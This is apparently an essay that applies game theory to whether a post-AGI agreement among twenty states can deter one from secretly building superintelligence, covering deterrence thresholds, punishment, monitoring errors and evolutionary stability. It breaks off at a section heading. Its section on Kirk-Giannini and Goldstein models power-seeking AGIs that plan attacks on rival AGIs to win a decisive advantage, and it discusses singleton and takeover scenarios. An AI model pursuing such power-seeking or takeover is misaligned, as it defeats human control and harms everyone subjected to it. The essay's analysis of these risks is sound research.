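# Which post-AGI social orders can resist a defector who builds more powerful AI

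## What a post-AGI order is and who could upset it

A post-AGI order is a division of power among states, firms, citizens or machines in a world where artificial general intelligence (AGI) is widespread. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. For example, twenty states might each run AGI of about the same strength, so that none can dominate the others, and agree to build nothing stronger. Then one of them secretly starts building a stronger system. If the other nineteen discover the project early, they can cut off its supply of chips, impose sanctions or attack it. If they discover it late, the defecting state may already have a superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people or AGI in almost every field, and may be too powerful to punish. Whether the agreement holds depends on what that state expects to gain, how likely the others are to notice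 in time, and whether any of them will accept the losses that come with acting.

That state hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from future attacks. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets a stricter test, under which an actor has the advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued to develop, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. Willingness matters because a weapon that is decisive for one actor can be useless to another. A terrorist group might accept a disease that kills 99% of humanity, but a democracy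 would not.

The essay's historical parallel is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely death toll, and the opportunity ended once the Soviets had bombers and missiles. Since then, nuclear deterrence has depended on the expectation that a country can strike back after being hit. An actor with a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to overcome that deterrent. It could destroy the other side's weapons or leadership first, shield itself from retaliation, or not care about the damage.

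### The orders and their possible defectors

In a multipolar order, several independent actors hold power and none can dominate the others. An egalitarian order is a multipolar order with many members of roughly equal power, like the twenty states. Two superpowers surrounded by weak states would form a multipolar order in this broad sense, but not an egalitarian one. Scholars of international relations would call it bipolar.

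The opposite extreme is the singleton, a single decision-maker at the top level of world power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he says a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton could contain great variety, as a liberal state does, and a superintelligent machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go unnoticed.

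Bostrom extended the concept to a moral code that spreads everywhere because those who follow it favour one another and can easily monitor compliance. This blurs the boundary with multipolar orders. If the twenty states could detect and crush every forbidden project, they would together come close to being a singleton, even though none ruled the others. The narrower sense, in which one state, institution or AI makes the decisions, is more useful for comparing orders because it distinguishes a ban that equals enforce on each other from one that a superior enforces on them.

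A defector is any state, firm, faction or AI system that breaks an order's limits to gain power over the rest. It need not be a full member of the order. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* considers a rogue employee who controls a powerful system for a few hours and a military coup that controls one for a few days. Neither could carry out a plan that needs months of factory production, but either might carry out one that needs only computers. The essay also distinguishes capabilities that still work once rivals know of them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while hidden. A company's secret drone swarm is the second kind, because the government would seize the drones if it learned of them. A state can coerce others by displaying its strength, but a firm or faction usually has to strike before anyone finds out, so a threat of punishment that restrains governments may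 do little to deter the people inside them.

### Where the question came from

In 2005, Bostrom was interested in the singleton as a solution to coordination problems. Independent powers may be unable to stop arms races, or to keep one group from seizing a decisive technology and using it against everyone else. A singleton could prevent both. But if it turns bad, the whole civilisation turns bad with it, and no healthier neighbour is left to overtake it, take in its refugees or serve as a model for reform. It might also last forever if surveillance became good enough to suppress every internal challenge. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and named a decisive lead in AI as one route. *Superintelligence* (2014) called that lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and contrasted the singleton with "multipolar scenarios",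 in which no single agent takes over.

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes in the book *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017) summarised them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In four of them, something keeps a new superintelligence from appearing: a "gatekeeper" AI prevents it, a human surveillance state bans the research, people give up modern technology altogether, or humanity has destroyed itself. The libertarian and egalitarian utopias rely on property rules to keep the peace, but those rules do not stop an owner or a commune from building something that makes the rules unenforceable.

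The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein ask how likely a single winner is, given that at least one AGI exists that plans strategically and seeks power. They call this the polarity problem, and they care about it because the outcome affects safety. Suppose each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then have a one in ten chance of sharing them, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the AGIs would be on humanity's side and could form coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a single winner could be safer if having many AGIs meant constant war, with people as the casualties.

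Their basic model has three quantities that matter: the time AT that the leading AGI needs to prepare an attack, the time DT that the second needs to prepare a defence, and the lag LT between them. The leader wins outright if

AT < LT + DT.

The defender starts late, so it has to make up the lag as well as build a defence. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack takes 6 days and the defence takes 3, with a few days' uncertainty in each, a single winner is practically certain. If the lag averages 15 days and the attack takes 30, with the defence still taking 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

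Being able to win is not yet a reason to try. In a fuller version of the model the leader attacks only if the gamble is worth more to it than leaving the others alone. With *p* for its estimated chance of victory and *u* for the value it puts on each outcome, the condition is

*p* × *u*(victory) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(failure) > *u*(no attack).

With invented values of 100 for victory, 10 for leaving the others alone and 0 for a failed attack, the leader attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 10%. If punishment lowers the value of failure to −90, the leader needs a chance above about 53%. If failure is no worse than never having tried, any chance is enough. More rivals also help deter an attack, because the attacker has to divide its resources among them and beat them all, and because each AGI is less sure that it is the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not conclude that more projects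 are better overall, since more projects also make dangerous systems harder to find and disable.

The model leaves out much that matters for the twenty states. It represents punishment only as the low value of a failed attack and does not specify who would bear the burden of inflicting it. Its AGIs cannot bargain, whereas the twenty states have already struck a bargain and need to know whether it will last. It also assumes that the contest happens only once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this last assumption by arguing that the first clash may well settle everything, and they list repeated interaction as future work.

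Since July 2025, a series of workshops has examined the wider question of which good arrangements could last. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, organised the first with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, according to an attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025). Its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed "which positive equilibria are stable, if any" among the topics to be explored. In his keynote, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition with agents that want only to multiply. Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push governments into treating their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which, if there are only two states, an equilibrium exists that preserves citizens' welfare, according to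 the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests are respected after AGI. He did not think humanity was obviously doomed, but the best plan still seemed to him to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also worried that the workshop would make outsiders think that experts were calmly handling the situation. A second workshop, held in San Diego on 3 December 2025, covered economics, culture and governance, and a third followed in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. The call for the third, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still included the question of what good stable states might be within reach.

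### From the race to AGI to the step beyond it

Many of the formal models that bear on this question are about the race to build AGI. They also apply after AGI if we treat the prize as a much more powerful AI, since there are still several contenders, a large reward for whoever gets there first and a temptation to break any agreement to go slowly.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom that concerns this later step. In it, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover point", after which the system mainly drives its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leading project therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, while its nearest rival, which started six months later, does not reach the crossover point until month fifteen. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic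 advantage. This widening gap has no effect in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, where only the times for attack, defence and lag decide the result. They leave open which treatment is more realistic.

It is also uncertain how long it would take to get from AGI to vastly superhuman AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast about a year, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* puts the transition at months to years and treats this as a reason to think a decisive lead is less likely, since several projects would be advancing at once. That reasoning does not apply to the twenty states, because nineteen of them have stopped development as they promised. Every month the secret project goes unnoticed adds to its lead, so a slower transition helps the nineteen only by giving them more time to find it.

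### Games, equilibria and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory offers a way to state such problems exactly. A game consists of players, the moves each can make, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player would do better by changing only its own move. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, and two or more players might gain by changing their moves together.

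The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Reduce the twenty states to two, and let each either keep the agreement ("cooperate") or build the stronger system ("defect"). The usual illustrative payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the first state's payoff given first:

| | Second state keeps the agreement | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First state keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
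| **First state builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the 5 the "temptation" to be the only defector, the 3 the "reward" for joint cooperation, the 1 the "punishment" for joint defection and the 0 the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. If the second state keeps the agreement, the first gets 5 by building and 3 by keeping it too. If the second state builds, the first gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. The first state therefore does better by building whatever the second does, and the same is true for the second. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to build, which gives them 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both kept the agreement.

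This result depends on the order of the payoffs, which is open to dispute. Suppose the states come to believe that a lone builder would probably lose control of its creation, so the payoff from building alone falls from 5 to 2. Each state then does best by keeping the agreement if its rival does, since 3 is more than 2, and joint restraint becomes an equilibrium. Joint building remains one too, since 1 is still more than 0, and which of the two occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Much of the disagreement over whether a ban on superintelligence could last is about how large the payoff from building alone would be.

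In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters. When the game repeats, their sizes matter too, and the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds the condition that twice the reward must exceed the sum of the temptation and sucker payoffs. Here 6 exceeds 5, so two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

Researchers studied repeated play from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The two colleagues often cooperated, even though defecting is the better choice in a single round. Each knew that the other could respond to a defection in the next round.

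## When the threat of punishment deters a bid for permanent dominance

In a repeated game, the same players play one game, the stage game, repeatedly and remember earlier rounds. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues knew that they would play a hundred rounds, which in theory should have destroyed their cooperation. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both players should defect in it. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens, neither gains by cooperating in round 99, and the same argument works backwards to round 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the only equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round is for both players to defect every time. The twenty states would face the same difficulty if they all expected that, from some known year on, nobody could find a secret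 project in time.

The argument fails when no round is certain to be the last. Each player then compares this round with an open-ended future, using a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1. If *δ* is 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 if it comes next year and 2.43 if it comes the year after. The University of Georgia lecture notes *Repeated Games* relate *δ* both to patience and to the chance that the game stops. The two effects multiply, so a government that values next year at 95% of this year, and sees a 10% chance each year that the whole order will collapse for unrelated reasons, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. After discounting, a payoff of *c* in every round adds up to *c*/(1 − *δ*), which is ten times *c* when *δ* is 0.9.

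### The grim trigger

Grim trigger is the least forgiving strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using it cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on defects in every round. Suppose two states both use it, and write *T*, *R* and *P* for the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs, which were 5, 3 and 1. A state that always keeps the agreement receives *R* in every round. A state that builds now receives *T* once and *P* in every later round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

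*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *δ*) and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state will keep the agreement if it values the next round at least half as much as this one and expects the other state to use grim trigger too. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75.

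Whether the agreement holds also depends on how quickly the other state responds. If a state can build for *k* rounds before anyone reacts, it collects *T* in each of them, and the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the agreement survives a delay of six years, since 0.9^6 is 0.53, but fails with a delay of seven, since 0.9^7 is 0.48. It can survive such a long delay only because, in this game, six years of cheating make the cheat no harder to punish.

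### What the folk theorem promises

Many other strategies can sustain cooperation, and the folk theorem describes the outcomes they can achieve. James Friedman proved a version of it in 1971. He showed that if players are patient enough, the threat of returning permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game after any defection can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to that equilibrium.

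Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger version, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition concerning rewards for punishers. In the two-state game, a state can always secure 1 by building. Its minimax payoff is therefore 1, the same as it gets when both build, so the stronger theorem allows no harsher punishment than a return to racing. If the others could also blockade or bomb the defector, its minimax payoff would be much lower, and that threat could sustain agreements that the threat of racing alone could not.

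The theorem does not guarantee cooperation. If each state expects the other to build in every round, then both doing so is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. In other equilibria, they take turns exploiting each other. *Repeated Games* concludes that, with so many equilibria, the theorem gives no sharp prediction about behaviour. An order could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and still collapse because its members expected it to.

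These results have a more serious gap when applied to the twenty states. They all assume that the same stage game repeats after a defection, with the same players and the same moves, so the victims always get another turn.

### When a successful defection ends the game

A state that gains a decisive strategic advantage can prevent other states from punishing it. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts this with overfishing, where fleets that cheat reduce their own future catch and the other fleets get many chances to respond.

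*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this formally with a nuclear standoff. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, *D* the damage from a reply and *I* the cost of the attempt. A first strike is worth making only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, a strike with a 10% chance of success (*π*) needs a prize worth 910 to be worthwhile, while one with a 90% chance needs a prize of only about 12. Between nuclear powers, a credible second strike keeps *π* small. But no second strike is credible against a rival whose aligned AI already dominates every domain, so any deterrent has to take effect before the rival gains that dominance.

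A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how much this changes. It applies Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's test of whether an attack is worth the gamble to payoffs that recur every year. Let a state receive *r* for each year in which it complies, *p* for each year of punishment and *w* for each year in which it dominates the rest. It can comply for ever or make one secret attempt to build a superintelligence. With probability *q* the others discover the attempt and stop it in time, and then punish the state for good. Otherwise it dominates for good. The state knows *q*, cares only about expected value, and takes it for granted that everyone else complies and that nobody will accuse it falsely. It is deterred if

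*q* × *p*/(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *q*) × *w*/(1 − *δ*) ≤ *r*/(1 − *δ*).

Every term contains the same factor, 1/(1 − *δ*), which cancels and leaves

*q* ≥ (*w* − *r*)/(*w* − *p*).

The right-hand side has the same form as the grim trigger condition, with the detection probability in place of the discount factor. Under grim trigger, the defector gains first and is punished later, so a more patient player gives the punishment more weight. A bid for permanent dominance ends in either permanent victory or permanent punishment, and patience increases the weight of both equally.

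Here *r* = 1, so payoffs are measured relative to the value of a year of compliance. The table shows the lowest detection probability that deters a bid under a mild punishment, which leaves the offender with 0.2 a year, and under a severe one, which leaves it with −5, much worse than having nothing.

| Yearly value of dominating | Detection needed if punishment leaves 0.2 | Detection needed if punishment leaves −5 |
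|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 94% |

The values are what the decision-maker thinks each outcome is worth, which can differ greatly from the money or territory it brings. After AGI, compliance might already bring great wealth and safety, and a contented government might value world domination at barely twice as much. A leader who wanted to remake the world, or who otherwise expected to be crushed by a rival, might value it at 100 times as much. *Why AGI is not like climate change* observes that the prize can drive the race even if it isn't real, as long as the decision-makers believe in it. An agreement among twenty states has to deter the most ambitious government that any of them has now or will have later.

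Patience starts to matter once the attempt requires an upfront sacrifice. Suppose *w* is 10, *p* is 0.2 and the others would catch the project 90% of the time, slightly less often than they need to deter an attempt without that sacrifice. An attempt then yields an average of 1.18 a year, against 1 for complying. If the project requires giving up the equivalent of three years' compliance at the start, and its result comes a year later, a state with a discount factor of 0.9 would not make the attempt. A state with a discount factor of 0.97 would, because it gives more weight to the many years of small average gains.

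McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found the same reversal in a model of war. Two sides compete for a prize in every period and must spend on arms whether or not they fight. Fighting destroys part of the current prize but eliminates the loser, so the winner takes every later prize and no longer has to arm. Suppose the prize is 100, a war destroys 40 of it and each side spends 10 per period on arms. Together they lose 40 by fighting now and save 20 in every later period, so war has the higher expected payoff for both once the discount factor exceeds two thirds. Threats of future punishment cannot prevent this, because the war eliminates the side that would carry them out. McBride and Skaperdas regard their result as compatible with the folk theorem, which concerns settings where the loser survives to retaliate.

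They tested the prediction in a laboratory, where subjects chose between a certain payment and a risky conflict. The subjects chose conflict more often when the game was likelier to continue, especially compared with a one-round game. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, ran experiments on a different model, in which two players divide a resource and one will later become stronger. Again, a higher chance of continued play led to more costly breakdowns, particularly once the subjects had gained experience. Neither experiment included a secret project, and small cash stakes are a poor guide to how a government would gamble with its survival. But the results make it harder to assume that far-sighted leaders will be peaceful. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, had already shown that this kind of war can start without a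 mistake by either side, because keeping the peace means giving up a chance of permanent advantage.

### The risk that the winner's own AI ruins it

A state that escapes detection might still lose control of the system it builds. Let *a* be the chance that it loses control and *z* the yearly value of that outcome to the state. The prize *w* in the detection condition then falls to the expected value (1 − *a*)*w* + *az*. Suppose *w* is 10, the punishment is the mild one of 0.2, and losing control is as bad as the severe punishment, so *z* is −5. A 30% chance of losing control lowers the detection requirement from 92% to 85%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 65%. At 60%, an undetected attempt is worth no more than compliance, so the state needs no outside deterrent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two rival states facing the same trade-off between the winner's advantage and the cost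 of an uncontrolled superintelligence.

This deterrent depends on the would-be defector's estimate of the danger. A government that trusts its engineers may put the chance of ruin at 5% when outsiders put it at 50%. The estimate will tend to fall as research on controlling AI improves, so this progress could make defection more tempting unless detection also improves. The danger deters a state only if holding back makes that state safer. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a leader that fails to align its AI brings ruin on the follower too. A state that expects a rival to build the dangerous system anyway has less to lose by building it first.

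### Punishing in time

In the illustration, *q* is the chance that the others both discover the project and stop it. If they discover 95% of projects, they must stop about 97% of those for *q* to reach 92%. If they discover only 90%, *q* falls short of 92% even if they stop every project they discover.

The shorter the breakout time, the better the monitoring has to be. Suppose the others have the same chance of discovering the project in each month that it runs. To discover 92% of projects, they need a monthly chance of about 19% if projects take a year and 57% if they take three months. If a response takes two months to organise, a discovery in the last two months comes too late. They then need a monthly chance of 22% for yearlong projects and 92% for three-month projects, which they would have to discover in the first month. A treaty that worked when superintelligence took a year to build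 could therefore fail when it took three months, even if intentions and inspections stayed the same.

Grim trigger is poorly suited to this setting. It punishes a defector by returning to the stage game's bad equilibrium, in which all twenty states build more powerful AI. The defector may welcome that race because it has a head start. The other nineteen states need a response that hurts the defector while it is ahead, such as cutting off its chips, freezing its trade or destroying its data centres.

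The punishment also has to last. Suppose sanctions end after ten years, the offender then returns to normal, and its yearly discount factor is 0.95. The ten years of sanctions carry only about 40% of the weight the offender gives to its whole future. With the mild punishment and a prize of 10, the probability of detection needed to deter it rises from 92% to nearly 97%.

### Punishing hard enough

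When dominating is worth 10, the severe punishment in the table lowers the detection requirement from 92% to 60%. Better detection and harsher punishment are therefore partial substitutes, although harsher punishment helps less when the prize is huge. At a prize of 100, the requirement is still 94% even with the severe punishment.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, worked out how to design punishments that sustain as much cooperation as possible. The group needs only one punishment for each player, the worst that the others could credibly carry out, and can impose it after any breach, large or small. Abreu calls the full set of punishments an optimal penal code. Twenty states would need 21 plans, one for normal times and one for punishing each member. If an offender resists its punishment, the others restart it, so resistance only postpones the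 return to normal.

Restarting the punishment works only if the offender is still weak enough to be punished again. A state that can continue its project in a bunker during a blockade gets closer to breakout with each month it resists. Other states would have to disable the project before relying on slower penalties such as sanctions.

### Punishment that is still worth carrying out

A threat deters only if the offender expects the others to carry it out. The nineteen have a clear reason to stop a project that would subjugate them. Once they have stopped it, they have much less reason to keep punishing the state responsible, which may be a valuable trading partner. Yet most of the deterrent comes from this later punishment. If the nineteen only stopped the project, leaving the offender with 0.9 a year instead of 1, deterring a bid for a prize of 10 would require a detection probability of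 98.9%.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) examines why two players might not carry out a threatened punishment. Under grim trigger, a single defection makes both players defect forever. If they can talk, the offender will propose that they resume cooperation, and the victim gains by agreeing. Both can foresee this, so neither has reason to fear the threat. Farrell and Maskin therefore doubt any threatened punishment that both players would rather abandon for another available equilibrium.

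In the prisoner's dilemma, one solution is for the offender to do penance by cooperating for a while as the victim defects, after which both cooperate again. With the payoffs used earlier, the offender receives 0 in each round of penance and the victim receives 5, which is more than the 3 it would get by forgiving at once. One round is enough to deter defection if the discount factor is at least two thirds, compared with one half under grim trigger. The offender will accept the penance if its discount factor is at least one third, because refusing only postpones it. Among the twenty states, penance might mean handing over chips, paying reparations and opening laboratories to foreign inspectors, all of which leave the punishers better off and so give them a reason to insist.

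Farrell and Maskin's analysis covers only two players. In a group of twenty, the offender can bargain with some of the others separately. It might offer three of its neighbours a share in the new system in return for blocking sanctions. Those three might accept even though the other sixteen would suffer, especially if they believed the offender's project was close to success.

Punishing can also hurt the punisher more than the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which each round of punishment holds the offender's payoff to 0 but leaves the punisher with −2. The punisher will go through with it only under threat of a longer punishment, whoever imposes that punishment must face the threat of a still longer one, and each step requires more patience than the last. No real player is patient enough to sustain the whole chain. In their solution for two players, both hold each other's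 payoffs down for a fixed period, restart the period if either resists, and then return to cooperation. With three or more, players who punished receive slightly higher payoffs afterwards. Which of the twenty states would bear the burden of punishing, and which would leave it to others, is a separate problem.

Rewards of this kind are possible only if the group can raise one member's payoff without raising everyone's equally. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a three-player game in which all players always receive the same amount. Whoever helps to punish therefore suffers exactly as much as the offender, so no credible threat can push anyone's average payoff below 1/4, even though the folk theorem would suggest a limit near 0. A threat to retaliate by wrecking the world economy or releasing an uncontrolled AI is severe, but it comes close to this case because nobody could spare the punishers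 or compensate them afterwards.

### False alarms

So far we have assumed that the nineteen never mistake an innocent state for a guilty one. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which such mistakes are possible. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so a low price may mean that a firm is cheating or just that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms start a price war of limited length. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war is a response to weak demand. The firms still have to fight these wars, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices.

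An unexplained rise in a state's electricity use could likewise come from a secret data centre or from ordinary industry. If monitors wrongly accuse each compliant state in 2% of years, then among twenty compliant states at least one would be falsely accused in about a third of all years, and an agreement run on grim trigger would last about three years on average. If a state also starts a real project in 1% of years and the monitors catch 90% of these projects, they would make about 29 accusations in a thousand state-years, of which 9 would be correct.

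False alarms also weaken deterrence directly by making compliance less attractive. If an honest state has a 10% chance of suffering the severe punishment of −5, the average value of compliance falls from 1 to 0.4 a year, and with a prize of 10 the detection requirement rises from 60% to 64%. This effect grows with the harshness of the punishment, so Abreu's advice to impose the worst credible penalty after any breach is safest where monitors rarely make mistakes. It is also safer for cartels, because a price war is easier to call off than an air strike.

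A group can reduce its errors by collecting more evidence before it acts. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players run statistical tests on one another's conduct and punish only when the evidence is strong enough. Under mild conditions on the tests, this restores a version of the folk theorem despite imperfect monitoring. But waiting for evidence is safe only if the defector gains little in the meantime. When breakout takes three months, a test that needs ten weeks of data may give a reliable result too late. The twenty states could respond to weak evidence with an immediate inspection and a temporary shutdown, and impose lasting penalties only when the evidence is strong. An innocent state that let the inspectors in would then lose a few weeks' use of its computers.

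### How small risks add up

Deterrence can fail even when the threats are adequate. A government may underestimate the monitors or fall to a coup, and a leader facing defeat at home may have little left to lose. Suppose each of the twenty states has a 99% chance of complying in any given year, and their failures are independent. The chance that all twenty comply for ten years is 0.99^200, or 13%. With two states it would be 82%. For a 90% chance that all twenty comply for ten years, each would have to be about 99.95% reliable every year.

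If the other states stopped 92% of defections, each state would have about a 0.08% chance a year of both trying and winning. Across twenty states, this adds up to a 15% chance that somebody wins within ten years, and 56% within fifty, if nothing else changes. These figures assume that states defect independently, but a discovery that made superintelligence much easier to build in secret would tempt many states in the same year. For a given average rate of defection, such clustering makes a decade with no defections more likely than 13%, but in a bad year the remaining members would have to find and stop several projects at once.

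## When a few defectors can take over a cooperative population

The previous calculations tested whether one state would be tempted to defect, and assumed that the other nineteen would keep monitoring and punishing as promised. Over several decades, those nineteen may change too, because governments copy neighbours that seem to be doing well and cut programmes that nobody has needed for years. Evolutionary game theory studies such changes by treating strategies as habits that spread through a population, by inheritance or imitation, when they earn more than the alternatives. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 with a study of animal contests (Han 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*), and Han has applied its methods to companies racing to develop AI.

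An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. The spread of an initially rare strategy is an invasion. Write *V*(*i*, *j*) for the total payoff to a player using strategy *i* against one using strategy *j*. According to *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, Maynard Smith's test is that for every alternative *j*, either

*V*(*i*, *i*) > *V*(*j*, *i*),

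or

*V*(*i*, *i*) = *V*(*j*, *i*) and *V*(*i*, *j*) > *V*(*j*, *j*).

While the invader is rare, almost everyone it meets is using *i*, so each strategy's success depends mostly on how well it does against *i*. If the two strategies do equally well against *i*, the few encounters with the invader determine which one does better overall.

For example, suppose a large population of states plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. They all start with tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. A few then switch to defecting in every round. The table shows the total discounted payoff to the strategy on the left.

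| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection** | 14 | 10 |

Since 30 is more than 14, the defectors die out. *The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) shows that with these payoffs tit-for-tat, like grim trigger, can resist constant defection at any discount factor above 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, defectors would need to make up more than 94% of the population to earn more than the rest. But tit-for-tat also has trouble displacing universal defection, because a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 while the defectors around it earn 10. It spreads only once it makes up about 6% of the population, when its users meet one another often enough to earn more than the defectors.

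### How the ability to punish decays

Tit-for-tat survives the defectors but fails the test against states that cooperate unconditionally. Suppose a few such states appear. Under the AI agreement, they would still build nothing forbidden, but they would have closed their inspectorates and would no longer join in sanctions. They earn 30 against tit-for-tat and 30 against each other, the same as everyone else. Both of Maynard Smith's conditions therefore end in a tie, and nothing pushes these states out. Their numbers can rise by chance, which biologists call neutral drift, and nobody will notice because everyone is still cooperating.

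A defector who enters this population earns 50 from an unconditional cooperator, which never retaliates, and 14 from a tit-for-tat player. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44% of the population, the defector's average exceeds the 30 that cooperators earn from one another, and defection spreads. Bendor and Swistak describe a simulation by Peyton Young and Dean Foster (1991), containing only these three strategies, in which drift destroyed cooperation in the long run even when almost everyone had started with tit-for-tat.

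Unconditional cooperators may spread through selection as well as drift. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that tit-for-tat players must keep track of what others did, which lowers their payoff slightly, while unconditional cooperators don't have to. If tracking takes 0.1 off the payoff each round, tit-for-tat players end up with 29 and unconditional cooperators with 30, so the unconditional cooperators spread. For a government, the equivalent of tracking is maintaining satellites, inspectors and forces on standby, and the case for cutting their budget gets stronger with every year without a defection.

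A cleverer strategy does not solve the problem. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proves the claim in its title for every strategy that never randomises. Its test of stability is more lenient than Maynard Smith's, because the common strategy may tie with a newcomer as long as it never does worse than the newcomer against any third strategy. Tit-for-tat fails even this test. Suppose some of its users become more forgiving and retaliate only after two defections in a row, and then a third strategy appears that defects in the first round and afterwards copies its opponent. A tit-for-tat player and this newcomer take turns defecting for the rest of the game, and the tit-for-tat player scores 23.7. The forgiving player scores 27 because it leaves retaliation to others, ignoring the opening defection and cooperating from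 then on.

A strategy includes plans for events that never happen while everyone follows it. Members whose plans have changed therefore look just like the others until such an event occurs, and there is always some event that would make the change an advantage. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) extended the result to every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and of similar games, provided the game is likely enough to continue. Some neutral newcomer can always spread by chance and give a second newcomer an advantage.

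This also means that a population can escape from universal defection. Among constant defectors, players who defect first and then copy their opponent behave just like everyone else, so they can become common by chance. They return the cooperation of anyone who cooperates for the first two rounds, and cooperation can then spread. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players, with no limit on how complicated their strategies could become. The populations went back and forth between cooperation and defection.

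Two results are more encouraging. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a pure strategy can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible history, including histories that only a mistake could produce. Mistakes help because they keep triggering the planned punishments, so a player who has quietly dropped those plans does worse. In the model of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), cooperation is generally stable, and random changes of strategy make it more resistant to neutral invasion. The twenty states could get some of this benefit by holding exercises in which each of them actually suspends chip exports for a week. These would expose any state that had lost the will or the means to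 do so before a suspension was needed.

### Why retaliators are still the hardest to dislodge

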